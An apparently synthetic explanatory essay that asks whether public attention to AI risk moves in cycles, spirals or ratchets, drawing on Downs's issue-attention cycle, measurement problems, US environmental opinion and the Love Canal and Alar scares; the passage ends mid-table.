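# Public attention to AI risk: does it move in cycles or in spirals?

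## What public attention to a risk means and how it is measured

Public attention to the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) surged in 2023, seemed to ebb, and surged again in September 2026. Observers disagree about what will happen next. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger thezvi saw "no signs of stopping". *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, said it was unclear where the interest would lead and that new AI legislation was unlikely before the end of the year.

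Similar surges came earlier with pollution, pesticides, nuclear power and climate change, and attention often faded while the danger remained. In *Up and down with ecology*, the American economist Anthony Downs (1972) gave the best-known explanation, a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in which a problem leaps into prominence, stays there briefly and fades while still largely unsolved. Other scholars describe a spiral, in which attention causes more attention and inattention more inattention. A third view is that attention works like a ratchet, with each surge leaving it higher than before. A campaigner who expects a cycle will hurry to pass a law within months, whereas one who expects a ratchet can let a bill take years. Silver (2019), in *Public Attention to Risks, Hazards, and Disasters*, noted that hazards researchers had given public attention comparatively little thought, although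 it connects information about a danger with action on it.

### Attention, concern and policy attention

Attention is how much time and space people, news media or governments give to an issue. *Anthony Downs, “Up and Down with Ecology”* (Gupta and Jenkins-Smith, 2015) equates a person's attention with the time and energy they spend thinking about the issue, and separates it from opinion, which is their beliefs and preferences. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked. In a survey, people can report concern about an issue they otherwise give little attention, because the question makes them think about it while they answer.

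Take a woman who tells a pollster that AI may well destroy humanity. In September 2026 she reads that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, has resigned with a warning that the technology could kill everyone. She mentions it to her husband, and within the hour she asks a chatbot to draft an email. Her concern is high and her attention amounts to a few minutes a month. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes this sequence as ordinary behaviour, and the polls leave room for many people like her. In a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, while 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The pollster David Shor, whose figures thezvi relayed, found after Coxon's resignation that 64 percent of voters thought a threat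 to human survival at least somewhat likely. Yet AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, about level with crime. (The two surveys asked different questions, so the step from 53 to 64 percent is no evidence of a trend.)

Policy attention is the attention that governments give to a risk, visible in hearings, bills, laws, budgets and new agencies. It need not move with media or public attention. Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner (2013), in *A Failure to Communicate*, criticised earlier policy scholars for assuming that media and public attention went together, and cited an older finding that media coverage sometimes precedes and sometimes follows the attention of government agencies. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, compared American opinion polls with changes in federal organisations across twelve policy areas. Public interest and government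 activity peaked in the same decade in seven areas. Government activity peaked a decade after public interest in four areas, and a decade before it in social welfare.

### The usual measures and their blind spots

The longest record of public attention in the United States comes from a question the polling company Gallup has asked since the 1930s: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words rather than choosing from a list, so an issue has to be on their minds already. This makes the question a better gauge of attention than a question about worry. Interviewers accept several answers, so when Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults by telephone in July 2026, the answers added up to 133 percent.

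It is still an impure gauge. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, pointed out that it mixes how important an issue is to people with how badly they think things are going. He put the point in a formula. Each person gives every issue *j* a weight *b*, and the weights add up to one. Each person also sees a gap between what he or she wants, *S*, and what policy or conditions deliver, *Q*. The answer to Gallup's question is then the issue with the largest product of weight and gap:

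most important problem = the issue *j* with the highest *b*ⱼ × |*S*ⱼ − *Q*ⱼ|

Wlezien allows for an exponent on the gap, but the simplest case, used here, leaves it at one. Suppose a voter weights the economy at 0.6 and AI at 0.4, and sees a gap of 5 on the economy and 6 on AI. The products are 3.0 and 2.4, so she names the economy. If the economy then improves and its gap shrinks to 3, its product falls to 1.8 and she names AI, although neither AI nor her view of it has changed. In Gallup's data for 1973 to 2000, Wlezien found that mentions of the economy rose when economic indicators worsened. Such mentions can change quickly. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, the share of people naming an economic problem rose from 28 percent in July 2026 to 38 percent in August, then fell to 31 percent in September.

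The question also measures small issues poorly. Gallup's published list for July 2026 did not include AI. The nearest heading, on the advancement of computers and technology, was below half a percent in every month from January to July except April, when it reached 1 percent. One percent of 1,200 people is twelve people, so a handful of interviews can double or halve the figure. Gallup could also classify a complaint that AI was taking jobs under unemployment.

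News counts are finer-grained. A researcher chooses a set of newspapers or broadcasters and a set of keywords, then counts the matching stories by week or month, and the result depends on both choices. A keyword search gives a front-page investigation the same weight as a passing mention, and it misses stories about a danger that reporters have begun to call by a new name. The count also falls when a newspaper cuts its staff and prints fewer stories about everything. Above all, a count shows what editors published but not who read it.

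Search volume measures readers' attention more directly, since anyone who types a query has spent at least a moment on the subject. But people search for many reasons, and a student looking for essay help adds as much to the total for "AI" as a frightened parent does. Google Trends, the usual source, also does not report absolute numbers. It divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period, then scales the results so that the highest point on the chart is 100. If a later surge is twice as high as an earlier peak of 100, the earlier peak drops to 50, and a reader who sees only the new chart may think the earlier surge was minor.

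For policy attention, researchers count hearings, bills and laws. These have exact dates and public records, but they depend on the legislative calendar as well as on legislators' interest. Understanding AI noted that the House of Representatives began a seven-week recess just as AI risk became a national political issue in September 2026, so a count of hearings for those weeks would be low regardless of members' interest. Much of what did happen left no official record. The Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* opens with two parents who stopped Representative Josh Gottheimer at his daughter's field hockey game to ask him about AI. Laws come later still, and their timing can mislead. A 2012 study cited by Wolfe and colleagues found that media coverage affected how fast a bill moved through Congress but had no direct effect on whether it passed.

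New agencies are the slowest measure of public attention and in some ways the most reliable. Peters and Hogwood used the *United States Government Manual* to count 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 on which the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. They preferred this record to budgets because such changes require an explicit decision, often a law, whereas spending can grow without anyone's attention when more people become entitled to a benefit. But they noted that a reorganisation may move offices around without changing their work. An agency's work can also change without a reorganisation being recorded. They cited the Army Corps of Engineers, which greatly changed its approach to the environment with hardly any change in its structure.

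### Shares and amounts

Each of these measures can give an amount, such as the number of stories about an issue, or a share, such as the percentage of all stories. The two can move in opposite directions, because the share falls whenever attention to all issues grows faster than attention to the one being measured.

The agency record shows that a topic's count can rise while its share falls. American federal organisations for natural resources went through 24 changes in the 1960s and 32 in the 1970s, but their share of changes across the whole government slipped from 7 to 6 percent because the total rose faster, from 344 to 509. Part of the rise in the count is an artefact, because Peters and Hogwood's "1970s" run to the middle of 1982. Per year, the increase is only from 2.4 changes to about 2.6. In international affairs, where the periods compared are equal in length, the count fell from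 27 in the 1940s to 20 in the 1960s, while the share edged up from 5 to 6 percent because changes across the whole government fell faster.

Whether to measure attention as a share or an amount depends on the claim being tested. Downs saw issues as competing for limited public interest, and a share measures that competition. If the claim is that a surge leaves lasting capacity behind, such as specialist reporters or permanent ministry staff, the amount is the better measure, because ten inspectors can do the same work whether the government employs a thousand other people or a million. A researcher who looks only at shares may report that an issue has faded when the number of people working on it has grown.

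### Four curves

The rival accounts predict different patterns of attention over time. The table gives an invented ten-year series for each, in arbitrary units that could represent news stories per week.

| Pattern | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 10 | 10 | 15 | 60 | 100 | 70 | 40 | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Upward spiral | 10 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 29 | 37 | 48 | 63 | 82 | 106 |
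| Ratchet | 10 | 10 | 15 | 60 | 100 | 70 | 45 | 32 | 30 | 30 |
| Punctuated equilibrium | 10 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 50 | 51 | 50 | 49 | 50 |

In a cycle, attention rises from a baseline, its usual level between surges, and then returns to it. In a ratchet, attention falls from its peak but settles at a higher level, in this example three times the old baseline. In the upward spiral, attention grows by 30 percent a year because every 100 stories in one year set off 130 in the next. The branching ratio is the average number of further stories that one story directly sets off, in this case 1.3. When the ratio is below one, each round of stories is smaller than the last. At 0.5, a burst of 100 stories leads to 50 more, then 25, and eventually dies away.

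The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used the term "punctuated equilibrium" for long periods of stability broken by short bursts of large change. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* describes it as a jump from one steady level to another that is much higher or much lower. Unlike in a ratchet, the level does not need to fall back after the jump. Baumgartner and Jones were trying to explain policy, so the pattern may appear in a budget while news coverage of the same issue spikes and fades.

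The rows for the cycle and the ratchet are identical up to year 6, so an analyst who has the data a year after the peak cannot tell from the curve which is under way. In the autumn of 2026, the latest surge of attention to AI was only weeks old. The two accounts are also partly compatible. Downs, as Peters and Hogwood quote him, held that problems that have been through the cycle almost always receive more attention on average than those the public has yet to discover. A full return to the baseline therefore simplifies his theory, and evidence of a ratchet does not refute it.

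Unlike the other patterns, the spiral describes a cause. Suppose a chemical tank bursts in year 3 of the ratchet series. A sudden, visible event like this, which draws attention to a danger, is called a focusing event. Newspapers report it, rival papers publish their own investigations, politicians react to those, and their speeches make further news. This is a spiral, because earlier stories cause most of the stories in years 4 and 5. Then readers tire of the subject, and the legislature sets up an inspection agency. Coverage drops, but the agency publishes findings every spring, reporters write them up, and attention settles at 30. The same history is therefore also a ratchet, which means only that attention is higher after the surge than before it. A researcher can establish a ratchet from the levels before and after, but establishing a spiral requires evidence about what prompted each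 story, since a run of new accidents could produce the same climb.

The literature uses "cycle" and "spiral" inconsistently. The cycle has one canonical statement, Downs's 1972 article, while "spiral" covers several theories, which differ on whether the driving force is journalists following one another, citizens taking cues from their neighbours, or politicians responding to coverage. Writers also use "cycle" more loosely. The environmental writer Donella Meadows applied it to a repeating media habit that runs from discovery through exaggeration to backlash and silence, and said she had watched it go through "two full turns on the environment". Wolfe and colleagues apply it to American crime policy in the mid-1980s, but they describe a spiral. Rising crime brought more coverage and public attention, which led to more lawmaking and then more coverage, and this continued after the crime rate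 had stopped rising.

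## The environment in the United States: the issue-attention cycle and its first test

In 1965 Gallup showed Americans a list of ten national problems and asked which three deserved the most attention from government. Only 17 percent chose air and water pollution, which put it ninth, just behind highway safety. When Gallup repeated the exercise in late April 1970, 53 percent chose pollution, and only crime ranked higher. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, gave these figures in a review of a decade of polling. In 1972 Downs set out to explain this surge. He thought that attitudes had changed much faster than the environment, so pollution alone could not account for the surge.

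### The five stages

In the first stage, which Downs called the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and has alarmed some experts or interest groups, but the public has not noticed it. Downs thought conditions were usually far worse at this stage than by the time the public took an interest, and he gave racism, poverty and malnutrition as examples. Pollution fits this pattern less well. According to Fortunato and Penteado's (2018) summary of his article in *A visibilidade de desastres ecológicos no século XXI*, he gave recent and easily perceived deterioration as the most obvious reason for the new concern.

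The next stage is "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". A series of dramatic events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, suddenly makes the public aware of the problem. People are frightened but confident that the country can solve it quickly. Downs traced this confidence to an American habit of treating problems as obstacles outside the structure of society, which can be removed with enough effort and without changing that structure. Earth Day, the nationwide demonstration of April 1970, had much of this mood. According to the Wilson Quarterly (1987), it dwarfed the earlier protests against the Vietnam War and gravely offended almost no one. In Manhattan, 100,000 people filled Fifth Avenue, where the attractions included a block-long plastic bubble of filtered air.

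In the third stage, the public realises that progress would require money and also sacrifices by large groups. The sacrifices are necessary because part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of people. Cars, for example, cause smog but also take people where they want to go. Downs accepted that technology can sometimes remove a harm without requiring much sacrifice, but he thought Americans began by assuming that it always would. Time's *The Rise of Anti-Ecology* described the same conflict. The biologist Barry Commoner argued that Americans would find the right answers through the democratic process once they recognised the problems. Time asked who would pay, and how a town in recession could expel a polluting factory when it badly needed the jobs.

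The fourth stage is a gradual decline in interest. Some people become discouraged, others feel threatened and avoid thinking about the subject, and others grow bored. Most feel some mixture of the three. Meanwhile, another issue is usually entering its own second stage and has the advantage of being new. The news media compete for audiences, so they hasten the change by moving on when they see that a problem is threatening many people and boring even more. Cost is therefore only one of Downs's reasons for the decline, since boredom and rival issues could end a surge even if the solution were cheap.

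In the post-problem stage the issue enters what Downs called a "prolonged limbo" of lesser attention, with occasional revivals. The issue does not return to where it began, because the surge of attention may have produced agencies and programmes that outlast it. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the federal government set up for its War on Poverty and which still existed after public attention to poverty had faded. But Congress replaced the office with the Community Services Administration in 1975 and abolished that agency in 1981.

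### Why pollution was supposed to fade slowly

Downs wrote that not every social problem goes through these stages, and that those that do generally have three features. First, most people suffer from the problem much less than some minority does. He usually put this minority at under 15 percent of the population, which could still be millions of people. Second, the suffering results from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few. Car owners and the highway lobby, for instance, gained from rules that kept fuel-tax revenue away from public transport. Third, the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. The riots drew attention to the conditions behind them while they were on television every night, but interest in those conditions fell sharply once the coverage stopped.

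These features explain why public attention fades better than why it rises. They can't be used to predict which of many neglected problems the public will discover next.

Downs placed the environment about midway through the cycle in 1972. He expected it to lose attention more slowly than most issues, and Fortunato and Penteado list five reasons. Pollution was visible and threatening, and it endangered much of the population. The public could blame it on a small group of rich and powerful villains, who could supposedly stop if they wanted to. It had created an anti-pollution industry with a financial interest in the issue, and Downs had already noticed companies with "eco" in their names. "Environmental improvement" was also so vague that almost anyone could claim to be working for it.

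Some of these reasons are hard to reconcile with Downs's three conditions. A danger to a large part of the population doesn't fit the condition that a problem harm only a minority. Blaming a few villains also hides the benefits that millions of drivers get from the arrangements that pollute. Kostoulas (2022), in *'Up With Ecology'*, took Downs to mean that the environment met all three conditions, but it is more consistent to read him as treating pollution as a borderline case, close enough to the usual pattern for attention to fade but different enough for it to fade slowly. The vagueness he counted as a strength could also be a weakness. *Time* complained that the rhetoric of ecology too often made the subject look like a confused mix of unrelated alarms.

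He was still confident about the direction, and he warned readers not to underestimate how easily the public becomes bored with something that does not immediately threaten it.

### One rise and one fall

A cycle in the ordinary sense repeats, and a theory of one should explain why. In describing his fifth stage, Downs says that an old problem "may sporadically recapture public interest", or that parts of it may become attached to whichever issue is dominant later, but he gives no regular cause for these revivals and no interval between them. According to Fortunato and Penteado, the political scientist Michael Howlett objected that the supposed cycle is really a linear sequence. He was right about the five stages, which describe one rise and one fall.

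This makes Downs's theory harder to test than it looks. The theory allows attention to return after ten years, as a spasmodic recurrence, or never to return, leaving the issue in limbo. Only sustained high attention would clearly contradict it.

Downs is more definite that a surge leaves a problem with more attention on average. Strictly, he was comparing problems that had been through the cycle with problems still undiscovered, rather than one problem before and after its surge. The average can also rise without any change in the baseline. Suppose newspapers usually print 10 stories a week about oil pollution, both before and after its discovery. If, after discovery, a spill raises the number to 60 in one year out of every five, the average doubles to 20, although coverage in the other four years is still 10 stories a week.

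Downs based the model on his own perception of public life rather than on counts. Peters and Hogwood therefore set out to supply some.

### Peters and Hogwood's test

Peters and Hogwood first noticed that Downs did not say whether the public realises the cost before or after the government acts. If it does so afterwards, the government will already have set up agencies, which do not automatically close when interest falls. To see what happened to such agencies, they sorted their 2,071 changes to American federal organisations by policy area, decade and kind of change. An initiation creates a new organisation. A succession replaces an existing organisation with one or more others that deal with similar problems or serve similar people. A termination abolishes an organisation without replacing it.

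The paper argues that Downs's surge explains only part of the activity in a peak decade, since otherwise almost all of it would have consisted of initiations. In commerce, 50 of the 102 changes in the 1930s were initiations, as President Roosevelt's New Deal tried to revive the economy. In the 1940s, 76 percent of the changes were successions. The paper suggests several reasons why governments keep reworking what a surge created. Governments that do a great deal in a hurry make mistakes and have to correct them later. Some problems end, as the Second World War did. Sometimes the only way to develop a programme is to replace the organisation that runs it, and sometimes a new administration has different priorities.

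Peters and Hogwood concluded that organisational change takes a cyclical form because almost every area had at least one clear peak decade. This test is lenient, because any uneven series has a highest decade, and a decade is too long to show a surge that lasts three or four years. Natural resources appears to peak in the 1970s only because the paper's 1970s cover more years than its 1930s. The area's annual rate was highest in the 1930s, at about 4.1 changes a year, compared with 2.6 in the 1970s.

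The environment provides little evidence, because Peters and Hogwood recorded only 33 changes there, 11 in the 1960s and 22 in the 1970s. Nine of the 15 initiations came in the 1960s, mostly or wholly before Earth Day. Subtracting initiations and successions from the 1970s total leaves 11 terminations, so half the changes in the environment's busiest decade were office closures.

Their comparison with public opinion used 79 Gallup polls taken between 1935 and 1981. For each decade they averaged the share of people who named an area as the most important problem, and they found the broad agreement in timing described earlier. In commerce, justice, education and the environment, they found that government activity peaked a decade after public interest, but there are problems with three of these four results. Changes in commerce peaked in the 1930s, so public interest would have had to peak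 in the 1920s, before the polls began. For education and the environment, the paper lists both total activity and initiations as peaking a decade after opinion, but its own counts put those two peaks in different decades, so at least one entry for each area must be wrong. The match for defence is also partly an assumption. During the war Gallup often asked for the most important problem "other than winning the war", so defence's first place in the 1940s is an inference from that wording and from "some common sense".

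### Did activity stay higher after the peak?

The paper's best-known result is that activity in areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s was on average 66 percent greater after the peak decade than before it. Peters and Hogwood concluded that activity falls from its peak but does not return to its earlier low level, which bears on the idea of a ratchet.

The "decades" in this comparison are unequal. The 1930s begin on 4 March 1933 and cover less than seven years, while the 1970s cover twelve and a half, so the totals make early activity look too low and late activity too high. Transportation had 20, 19 and 20 changes in the three decades before its peak in the 1960s and 22 in the decade after. Although the total was slightly higher in the 1970s than in the 1930s, the annual rate was lower, at 1.8 changes compared with 2.9.

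Peters and Hogwood give no yearly rates. Those in the table are a recalculation, which divides their counts by the length of each period.

| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before | Changes per year after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 | +139% |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 | +50% |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 | −36% |
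| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 | +92% |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 | −20% |

The average increase across the five areas is 45 percent, and most of it comes from defence. In the other four, the combined rate rises from 6.6 to 6.8 changes a year, or 3 percent. Defence is also a poor test of Downs's theory, because he was writing about domestic problems. Peters and Hogwood themselves observed that nobody could expect the Second World War to fade through the attention cycle.

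The published average also depends on which areas it includes. The paper lists education, but not housing, among the areas with more activity after the peak. Education had its largest count in the 1970s, however, so the data contain no later period to compare. Treating education as a 1960s peak and excluding housing raises the average of the yearly rates to 71 percent, near the published 66. Peters and Hogwood do not show their calculation, so this may be a coincidence.

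The fall in housing changes partly reflects a wider decline. The whole federal government made about 35 organisational changes a year after the 1940s, compared with 53 from 1933 to 1939, so housing's share of all changes hardly moved, from 4.5 to 4.3 percent. The paper also claims that new initiations tend to be more frequent after a peak, but the evidence is mixed. Their yearly rate doubled in defence, rose in welfare and edged up in transportation, but it was level in international affairs and fell by more than half in housing. A lasting increase seems clear in welfare and plausible in international affairs, but the figures do not establish it as a general rule.

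Even correct rates would test Downs's claim imperfectly, since they count changes to organisations rather than the organisations themselves. If Congress creates an inspection agency in 1965 and leaves it alone for fifteen years, the agency may keep the issue active throughout, yet it adds only one event to the record. If Congress abolishes it in 1980, the closure counts as renewed activity. Peters and Hogwood discuss the case where an organisation continues unchanged, which they call maintenance, but their data don't record it.

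### American opinion after 1972

Polls come closer to what Downs was describing. At first they seem to confirm his forecast of a slow decline, and even to make it look too cautious, because a fast decline had already begun when he made it. The pollster Louis Harris asked Americans to name the two or three biggest problems they wanted the president or Congress to deal with. Resources for the Future reported that mentions of pollution and ecology dropped sharply after 1970. The institute attributed the drop to the rise of other issues (the energy crisis, unemployment, and inflation combined with stagnation) and to the lack of prominent news coverage since 1972, apart from the occasional oil spill.

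Concern moved the other way. When Harris asked directly about air pollution, the share of respondents who called it a "very serious" problem rose from 34 percent in 1973 to 66 percent in the autumn of 1976. For water pollution, the share rose from 40 to 67 percent. Anyone who saw only the answers to the first question would have wrongly concluded that Americans had stopped caring about pollution.

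This raises doubts about one of Downs's reasons for the decline in attention, though it does not refute his account of attention itself. If people had turned away because they discovered the cost, they should have become less willing to pay. But the Opinion Research Corporation found that the share preferring higher prices and taxes with environmental protection to lower prices with more pollution rose from 60 percent in 1975 to 68 percent in 1977. In the 1977 survey, 55 percent agreed that improvements must continue regardless of cost, and only 19 percent said that protection already cost more than it was worth. In another 1977 poll, 47 percent thought the government spent too little on the environment, and 11 percent thought it spent too much, up from 7 percent in 1973.

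People gave more weight to the costs of environmental protection when a survey question named them. In one question, 42 percent chose expanding industrial production and jobs, 29 percent chose reducing pollution, and 18 percent said both mattered. In the summer of 1977, 48 percent would accept weaker air pollution laws to produce more coal, while 41 percent would not. Hornback, in a dissertation on opinion between 1968 and 1972, found that opposition to the environmental movement had become dominant by the end of that period. He read it as essentially an economic reaction by middle- and lower-class people who saw a threat to their occupations and way of life. Downs's third stage probably describes these people well, but competition from other issues explains more of the decline in attention among the public as a whole. Dutch research that Kostoulas summarises supports this, since attention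 to the environment rose in prosperous years and fell when the economy weakened.

Attention may also have declined because the problem had become smaller. Another Resources for the Future article, on the environmental issues of the 1980s, reported that concentrations of sulphur dioxide and suspended particles had fallen by about 20 percent nationally since 1970. Carbon monoxide, ozone and nitrogen oxides had improved less, and Los Angeles remained a problem area. Almost six in ten Americans told Harris in 1976 that the country was making progress on air and water pollution. Progress cannot explain the whole decline in attention, since the share who thought pollution very serious was rising in the same years. But people who believe somebody is dealing with a danger have less reason to mention it to a pollster unprompted, even if they are not bored with it.

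By 1996 Resources for the Future was describing the environment as a universal concern on which Americans had agreed. People wanted toxic waste sites cleaned up and left the details of the legislation to their representatives. The environment was no longer among the top problems people named unprompted, but it could return when the settlement seemed to be in danger, as it had under President Reagan's appointees. This gives a reason for attention to restart that Downs's model lacks. In his account, an issue stays in limbo until an event or a related problem revives it. Here the trigger is a threat to what the earlier surge achieved, so a country with no environmental laws to defend could not have had this kind of revival.

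A second, broader wave of attention peaked around 1990. Meadows wrote in 1995 that the backlash against it began in 1991, though she thought the public's interest had never declined. She remembered the first wave of media attention as lasting almost a decade, whereas Resources for the Future saw little prominent coverage after 1972. Both accounts are impressions rather than counts of stories, so they don't establish how long the first wave lasted.

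Downs correctly predicted that the environment would lose its place among the problems Americans named first, but it happened at a different speed than he expected. Continued concern fits his remark that problems do not return to obscurity, but not his picture of a public too discouraged or bored to care. The second wave fits his "spasmodic recurrences", but a wave in 1980 or 2000 would have fit too, because he did not say when to expect one.

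## Love Canal and Alar: how alarm can feed on itself

Downs thought that dramatic events start a surge of attention, but he did not explain how alarm spreads from person to person. Later writers on risk took up that question, and two American chemical scares became their standard examples. In 1978 residents of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State, became convinced that buried waste was poisoning them. In 1989 television viewers heard that Alar, a chemical used on apples, could give their children cancer. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes both scares in detail. Kuran, an economist, and Sunstein, a legal scholar, thought the public had greatly overestimated the dangers. They took much of their evidence from Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist who was also sceptical, so their account is safer to rely on for dates than for judgements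 of the science.

### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste into Love Canal, an abandoned waterway that feeds into the Niagara River. It covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local board of education for one dollar. More than 200 houses went up in the area, and the old canal became the site of a school and a playground. In 1976, after several unusually wet years, the canal overflowed. State officials identified it as a major source of an insecticide found in Lake Ontario fish, and the local press began to report black sludge, nauseating smells and children with burns.

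Officials knew at the time that basements near the dump contained low levels of carcinogens. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed this in early 1978 but considered the levels harmless and the water safe to drink. Lawsuits kept the residents' complaints in the news. In June Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, read about the dump in the *Niagara Falls Gazette* and began going from door to door with a petition. The local health department responded with blood tests that showed no sign of leukaemia. But it did not explain the numbers, and one mother burst into tears when she read them.

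In early August the state health commissioner, Robert Whalen, declared a public health emergency and asked for 25 pregnant women and children under two to be moved out temporarily. This further alarmed the other residents, who wanted to know why a place too dangerous for an infant was safe for them. Governor Hugh Carey, who faced a close election, soon agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense. President Jimmy Carter declared a federal emergency on 7 August.

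Within days, scientists who re-examined the evidence began to say others had overstated the danger. Carey toned down his statements, but the fear grew. In early 1979 Congress heard about studies that reported extremely high rates of miscarriage, nervous breakdown and urinary disease. According to Kuran and Sunstein, other researchers thoroughly discredited these figures two years later, but at the time anyone who questioned them risked fierce criticism. In May 1980 the *New York Times* put a leaked study on its front page before the EPA's reviewers had examined it. The study had found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. That month residents held two EPA officials hostage, and Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families.

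Later in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. The EPA had been drafting such a law before coverage of Love Canal began in 1978, but Kuran and Sunstein consider the publicity crucial to its passage. In polls at the time, 80 percent of Americans wanted prompt federal action. Congress authorised another $6.9 billion in 1986 and $5.1 billion in 1990.

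### Alar

Growers sprayed Alar on apples to keep them on the tree longer and improve their appearance. About 1 percent of it was UDMH, a suspected human carcinogen. In January 1989 the manufacturer, Uniroyal, was halfway through a two-year animal study. Rats and mice exposed to moderate amounts of Alar had no more tumours than usual, but those exposed to high levels of UDMH had more. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, extrapolated from these interim results to children. It estimated that one in 4,200 exposed preschoolers would develop cancer as a result, or between 4,700 and 6,200 children.

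In late February the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast the claim in front of a picture of an apple marked with a skull and crossbones. The NRDC had planned for consumers to hear the message from many outlets within a short time, so that coverage would then continue on its own. The actress Meryl Streep founded a campaign group. One caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump, and many schools stopped serving apples.

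The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000, about 1/26 of the NRDC's figure, but demand for apples had collapsed by the time it announced this. Washington State's apple industry alone lost at least $125 million in six months. The growers themselves asked Uniroyal to withdraw Alar. In June the company agreed to stop selling it in the United States, apparently to avoid a costly dispute with the EPA over cancelling the chemical's approval. The EPA ended its use on food in November.

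Superfund, created after Love Canal, gave officials a reason to keep finding and cleaning waste sites, and each site could become news. But once Alar was off the market, little remained to report except the growers' lawsuit against CBS, which they lost.

### Five accounts of the feedback

Kuran and Sunstein begin with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has seen ten reports about poisoned basements will think they are common. If she mentions her fear to others, she gives them another example to remember. An availability cascade is a chain reaction in which a belief seems more plausible as more people express it, which leads still more people to express it. Some people join because they lack information and reasonably assume that their neighbours know something. Others have doubts but keep quiet, or pretend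 to agree, to avoid looking callous. Kuran and Sunstein call activists, companies and officials who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs". Gibbs was one by this definition, and she once took two coffins to the state capitol to keep Love Canal in the news.

Small differences between people can decide whether a cascade starts. Imagine ten neighbours who differ in how many others must protest before they will. One needs nobody else, another needs one person, another needs two, and so on up to nine. The boldest neighbour protests, the next joins her, and eventually all ten are protesting. If the second neighbour were slightly more cautious and waited for two others, the boldest would protest alone. The waste is the same in both cases, so the amount of alarm is weak evidence of the size of the danger.

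Kuran and Sunstein count mass alarm as a cascade only if some people's fear causes fear in others. A plane crash that frightens millions of viewers independently does not qualify. Their evidence that fear spread this way at Love Canal comes largely from Gibbs's memoir, which describes neighbours meeting, talking and worrying together. They have much less evidence that people feigned agreement. Respondents risk little harm to their reputations by disagreeing with a pollster, yet 80 percent supported federal action, which suggests that most people were sincere. Pretence is more plausible among officials, who had careers to protect.

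The social amplification of risk framework covers a wider range of influences. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) compares society to a chain of transmitters. Scientists, agencies, newspapers, activists and friends are "stations" that receive a message about a danger, strengthen or weaken parts of it, and pass it on. The amount of coverage, disputes among experts, dramatic presentation and symbolic words such as "dump" can all make the message more alarming. People then act on the message, and the effects "ripple" outward. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25 percent.

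In this framework, distortion can begin before the press or the public hears anything. When the EPA assessed the fumigant ethylene dibromide in 1984, it concentrated on food and groundwater because the public was intensely worried about both, although it knew that leaded petrol was another significant source of exposure. The framework also allows for attenuation, in which stations weaken a warning, and Kasperson and colleagues gave indoor radon and smoking as examples. It is hard to refute because it can accommodate either too much alarm or too little. Kasperson and colleagues called it a fledgling framework and did not claim that it could predict which dangers would cause an outcry. One part of it has some experimental support from a study cited by Jagiello and Hills (2018), in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain and the message amplified the risk as it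 travelled.

Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge and later a Supreme Court justice, put government at the centre of the process in his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*. In his account, the public misjudges a risk and demands action, and Congress responds with strict, detailed laws. Regulators must apply these laws with uncertain science, so they make cautious assumptions that can produce alarming estimates. The estimates and the regulators' inconsistent decisions reduce public trust, and people demand still stricter laws. This circle could continue even if journalists never copied one another. Government action also fed alarm at Love Canal, where Whalen's order was meant to protect the most vulnerable residents but frightened everyone else.

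The Dutch media researcher Peter Vasterman studies this copying. Vasterman (1995) warned that a sudden increase in news about a social problem need not mean that the problem is getting worse. Ten years later he defined a media hype as a "media-generated, wall-to-wall news wave" that starts with one event and grows through reinforcement within the news media. Vasterman (2018), in *From Media Hype to Twitter Storm*, illustrated the mechanism with a study of crime reporting by the sociologist Mark Fishman. One television reporter grouped three minor stories as crimes against the elderly. Other reporters then looked for more cases, and each one they found confirmed the theme, even though such crimes may not have become more common. Two German researchers, Kepplinger and Habermeier, tested this with events that journalists cannot cause, such as earthquakes. They found that the media were much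 more likely to report similar events after a prominent one.

In 2007 the communication researcher Michael Slater described a smaller loop, within one person, which he called a reinforcing spiral. Someone worried about chemicals chooses programmes about chemicals, the programmes strengthen the worry, and the worry affects what she chooses next. These spirals can divide people, because a viewer who thinks the fears are nonsense will choose other programmes and become more certain that they are. A nation could therefore contain thousands of spirals while total attention to chemicals stayed the same.

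These accounts are compatible, and several of the processes could have operated at Love Canal at once. They require different evidence, however.

| Account | What feeds the growth | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability cascade | People adopt or feign the beliefs they hear from others | Views change after contact with neighbours, or differ between public and confidential settings |
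| Social amplification | Messages become more alarming as people and institutions pass them on | The same message is stronger at the end of the chain than at the beginning |
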